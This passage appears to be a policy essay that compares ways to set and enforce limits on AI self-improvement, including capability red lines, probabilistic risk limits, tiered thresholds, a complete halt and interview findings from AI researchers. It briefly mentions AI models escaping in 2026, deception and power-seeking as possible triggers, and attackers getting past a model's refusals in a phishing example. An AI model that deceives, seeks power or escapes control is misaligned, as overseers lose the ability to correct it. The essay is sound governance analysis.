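In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That may well be true, but outsiders have no agreed measurement to confirm it.

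The critic proposes returning to a fixed line. Developers would halt when a model could succeed half the time at a task that takes a skilled person two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide when a model had reached that point. The critic admits that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" but thinks a concrete commitment matters more. The proposal is easier to state than either company's threshold, but it relies on METR's measurements of task length, which depend heavily on judgement calls.

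### A limit on estimated risk

A limit on risk would apply to the harm itself. A government might forbid any model that adds more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, a limit similar to the nuclear one Segerie cited. The limit could stay the same as models changed, and its supporters could point out that people accept similar risks from reactors and aircraft. Somebody would still have to pick the number, but that number would be easier to defend than a test score.

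Estimating the risk is the hard part. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined what such a limit would require for cyberattacks. They want thresholds to be clear, numerical, based on evidence and practical to apply. They found that many existing thresholds rely only on test scores or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks.

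They propose a Bayesian network, a model that breaks a harm into linked events and gives each event a probability that depends on the events before it. They illustrate the method with phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money.

Take an invented example in which an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past a model's refusals. The attacker tricks 10% of targets into giving up their passwords with the model's help, and 4% without it. A stolen password leads to a serious breach 20% of the time. The chance of a serious breach per target is then (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4%) × 20%, or 1.16%, compared with 0.8% if the model did not exist. If testers then find that attackers get past the refusals 80% of the time, the result rises to 1.76%. That would put the model over a limit of 1.5%, and everyone could see that the new test result was the reason.

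The weakness is that errors in the inputs build up. Suppose an estimate multiplies five inputs, and experts know each only to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of nearly 12 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could mean anything from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 117,000. If all five inputs are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 243. Two honest teams could easily put the same model on opposite sides of the limit, and a rival that distrusted the result could dispute any of the inputs.

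Nuclear engineers have better estimates because they can list a reactor's parts and the ways each one fails, as an American study did on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this method transfers badly to AI because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings, so nobody can list all the ways they might fail, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and the field has no agreed definition. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold even for cyberattacks, where there is far more data than on engineered pandemics.

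Developers could argue that each model is safe without estimating probabilities. OpenAI's proposed safety documents for training runs would work this way, though OpenAI accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also rely on "a strong argument" for safety. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, so it wants third parties to judge the arguments, which means rivals would have to trust those third parties.

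### Several lines, or one line with adjustable details

Regulators could also replace one line with several, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements below its self-improvement threshold.

The invented figures used earlier for a misplaced line show how much a second line would help. A model's harm was x²/100 at a score of x, full safeguards cost 25, and the best single line, at 50, gave an average cost of 16.67. Suppose we add light safeguards that cost 5 and halve the harm. The best rule then requires light safeguards from a score of about 32 and full ones from about 63, and the average cost falls to about 15.5, a modest saving of 7%. The larger benefit is that a developer pays only 5 at the first line instead of 25, so it has less reason to hold a model's score just below that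 line.

But rivals would have to agree on two cut-offs instead of one. If they had a 70% chance of settling on the same cut-off each time, they would settle on both only 49% of the time. They would also have to agree on what the tiers mean, not just their names. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a "Critical" tier for hacking, but the definitions that Jackson and colleagues set out are different. A model is Critical at Microsoft if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help with finding and exploiting major flaws, but at OpenAI only if it can attack well-defended systems largely by itself, so a model could be Critical at one company and not at the other.

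Another compromise, which Segerie suggested, is for governments to fix the political promise and let experts revise its technical meaning. People could repeat the promise in a sentence, while experts updated the tests as models advanced.

OpenAI proposed something like the expert half of this in September 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), national AI safety institutes would help develop shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI said it did not intend the framework to license models or require testing before release. Experts would keep the measurements current, but governments would not have promised to act when a measurement got too high.

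OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* refers to "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve", which implies that rules would only get tighter. A treaty could build this in by letting a majority of the experts tighten the limit but requiring all of them to agree before loosening it. This would also make lobbying for a looser limit less effective. But a limit set too low by mistake would be very hard to correct, and would keep harmless models off the market.

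### Stopping altogether

The simplest rule is a complete halt. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) compares the spread of a policy to the game of Telephone, in which a whispered message changes as players pass it on. According to the post, anyone coordinating a large number of people can convey "about five words". Someone who hears a garbled version of "Shut it all down" can work out the original. A conditional version, such as shutting down if models show unprompted deception and power-seeking, is much more fragile, because each person who passes it on can decide what counts as evidence, and companies can press for the reading that suits them.

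A halt would still need a cut-off, because officials would have to decide which projects it covers. The same post predicts that a ban on AGI research outside one approved organisation would use a compute threshold, although it criticises such numbers for being open to argument. The number would matter less here because it would only help enforce a rule that people already understood. Inspectors can also count large collections of chips, so a rival could check a halt on large training runs more easily than a limit on what models can do. But governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved.

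The most obvious objection to a shutdown is that, as the post accepts, it would have "massive negative consequences" for people's finances and careers. The post predicts that many of them would rally around something else. The earlier figures for a ban, in which a model's benefit was x/2, give a rough idea of the loss to society. Banning every model loses 2.08 on average compared with the best line. That is about seven times the loss from a ban that starts ten points too late, but only a fifth of the loss from having no ban. A halt therefore looks reasonable if the alternative is no limit, but poor if governments can agree on even a badly placed line.

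A halt also competes with other simple ideas. The post favours a policy it calls "Only One Org", in which governments would let only one organisation do AGI research and close or merge the rest. As more countries joined, the others would have more reason to join too. Fewer people would then have to agree to a halt if one became necessary, but the post warns that a large, closed organisation might get used to danger and carry on. A commenter proposed an "AI summer", a pause in fundamental research while people enjoy the benefits of existing AI. Schelling found that people converge on an option when it is the only one of its kind, but a halt is one of several simple proposals.

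A halt is probably hardest to agree on now, when companies have so much to lose from it. A commenter on the critic's post said that pausing right away would be ideal but that a future red line is more politically acceptable. The history of the 14-day embryo limit supports this, since scientists accepted the limit when none of them could reach it.

Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a middle course, in which AI development moves only as fast as confidence in safety allows, with a coordinated slowdown when necessary. Most people could agree with that, but the proposal doesn't specify whose confidence counts.

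The table compares all these triggers with a fixed line.

| Trigger | Can people state it in a sentence? | Can a rival check it? | Does it stay current? | Can supporters explain where it is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line on an ability | yes, if it is as simple as "no unapproved copying" | only with access to the model | no, because tests become too easy | rarely |
| Speed of progress | yes, but the terms need long definitions | no, because the fastest work may be internal | yes, if testers can still measure progress | no, two and five are equally open to dispute |
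| Estimated risk | yes | no, because estimates vary too much | yes | yes, by comparison with other industries |
| Several tiers | no | only with access to the model | partly, because regulators can add tiers | rarely, but less depends on each one |
| Fixed promise, expert details | yes | only if the experts have access | yes | partly, because the experts can give reasons |
| Complete halt | yes | partly, by counting chips | yes, if governments keep lowering the compute limit | yes, but not which research it covers |

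None of the alternatives has all four qualities. Estimated risk is the easiest to defend, but very hard for a rival to check. A fixed promise with adjustable details comes closest to keeping the advantages of a red line, if the experts can see the models and resist pressure to loosen the limit.

### What AI researchers said

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers, who included academics and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were divided on whether red lines for autonomous research were a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems with them.

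One problem was how to define the line. A participant who works on forecasting at a nonprofit said that a more concrete red line becomes more "decoupled" from the risk. For example, a regulator can measure a benchmark score exactly, but a model could pass the benchmark without starting the runaway process that people worry about. OpenAI's reference to a "superhuman research-scientist agent" is close to that worry but comes with no test.

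Another objection was about timing. A former employee of a leading AI company said that lines set too early could hold back beneficial development, while lines set too late are useless when people need them. A researcher at one of the companies thought that if governments banned an ability expected in the near future, it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once AI reached it, and the ban would have done harm. He preferred rules that change as evidence comes in. These are good reasons to doubt any particular line but weaker reasons to have none, because a government that waits for evidence may be acting after the research has sped up.

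Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce the lines. One called it "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Another former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule will lead to mistakes that a well-informed official would avoid, but a developer can't negotiate an exception to it.

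Almost all the participants supported transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. They suggested compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their AI research and more information about the models companies use internally.

The study is small. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they did not choose at random, and held the interviews before the escapes of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Transparency also leaves open what a government should do when a report is alarming, and transparency may need a threshold of its own. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its policy requires an outside review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the self-improvement threshold, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for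 one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers.
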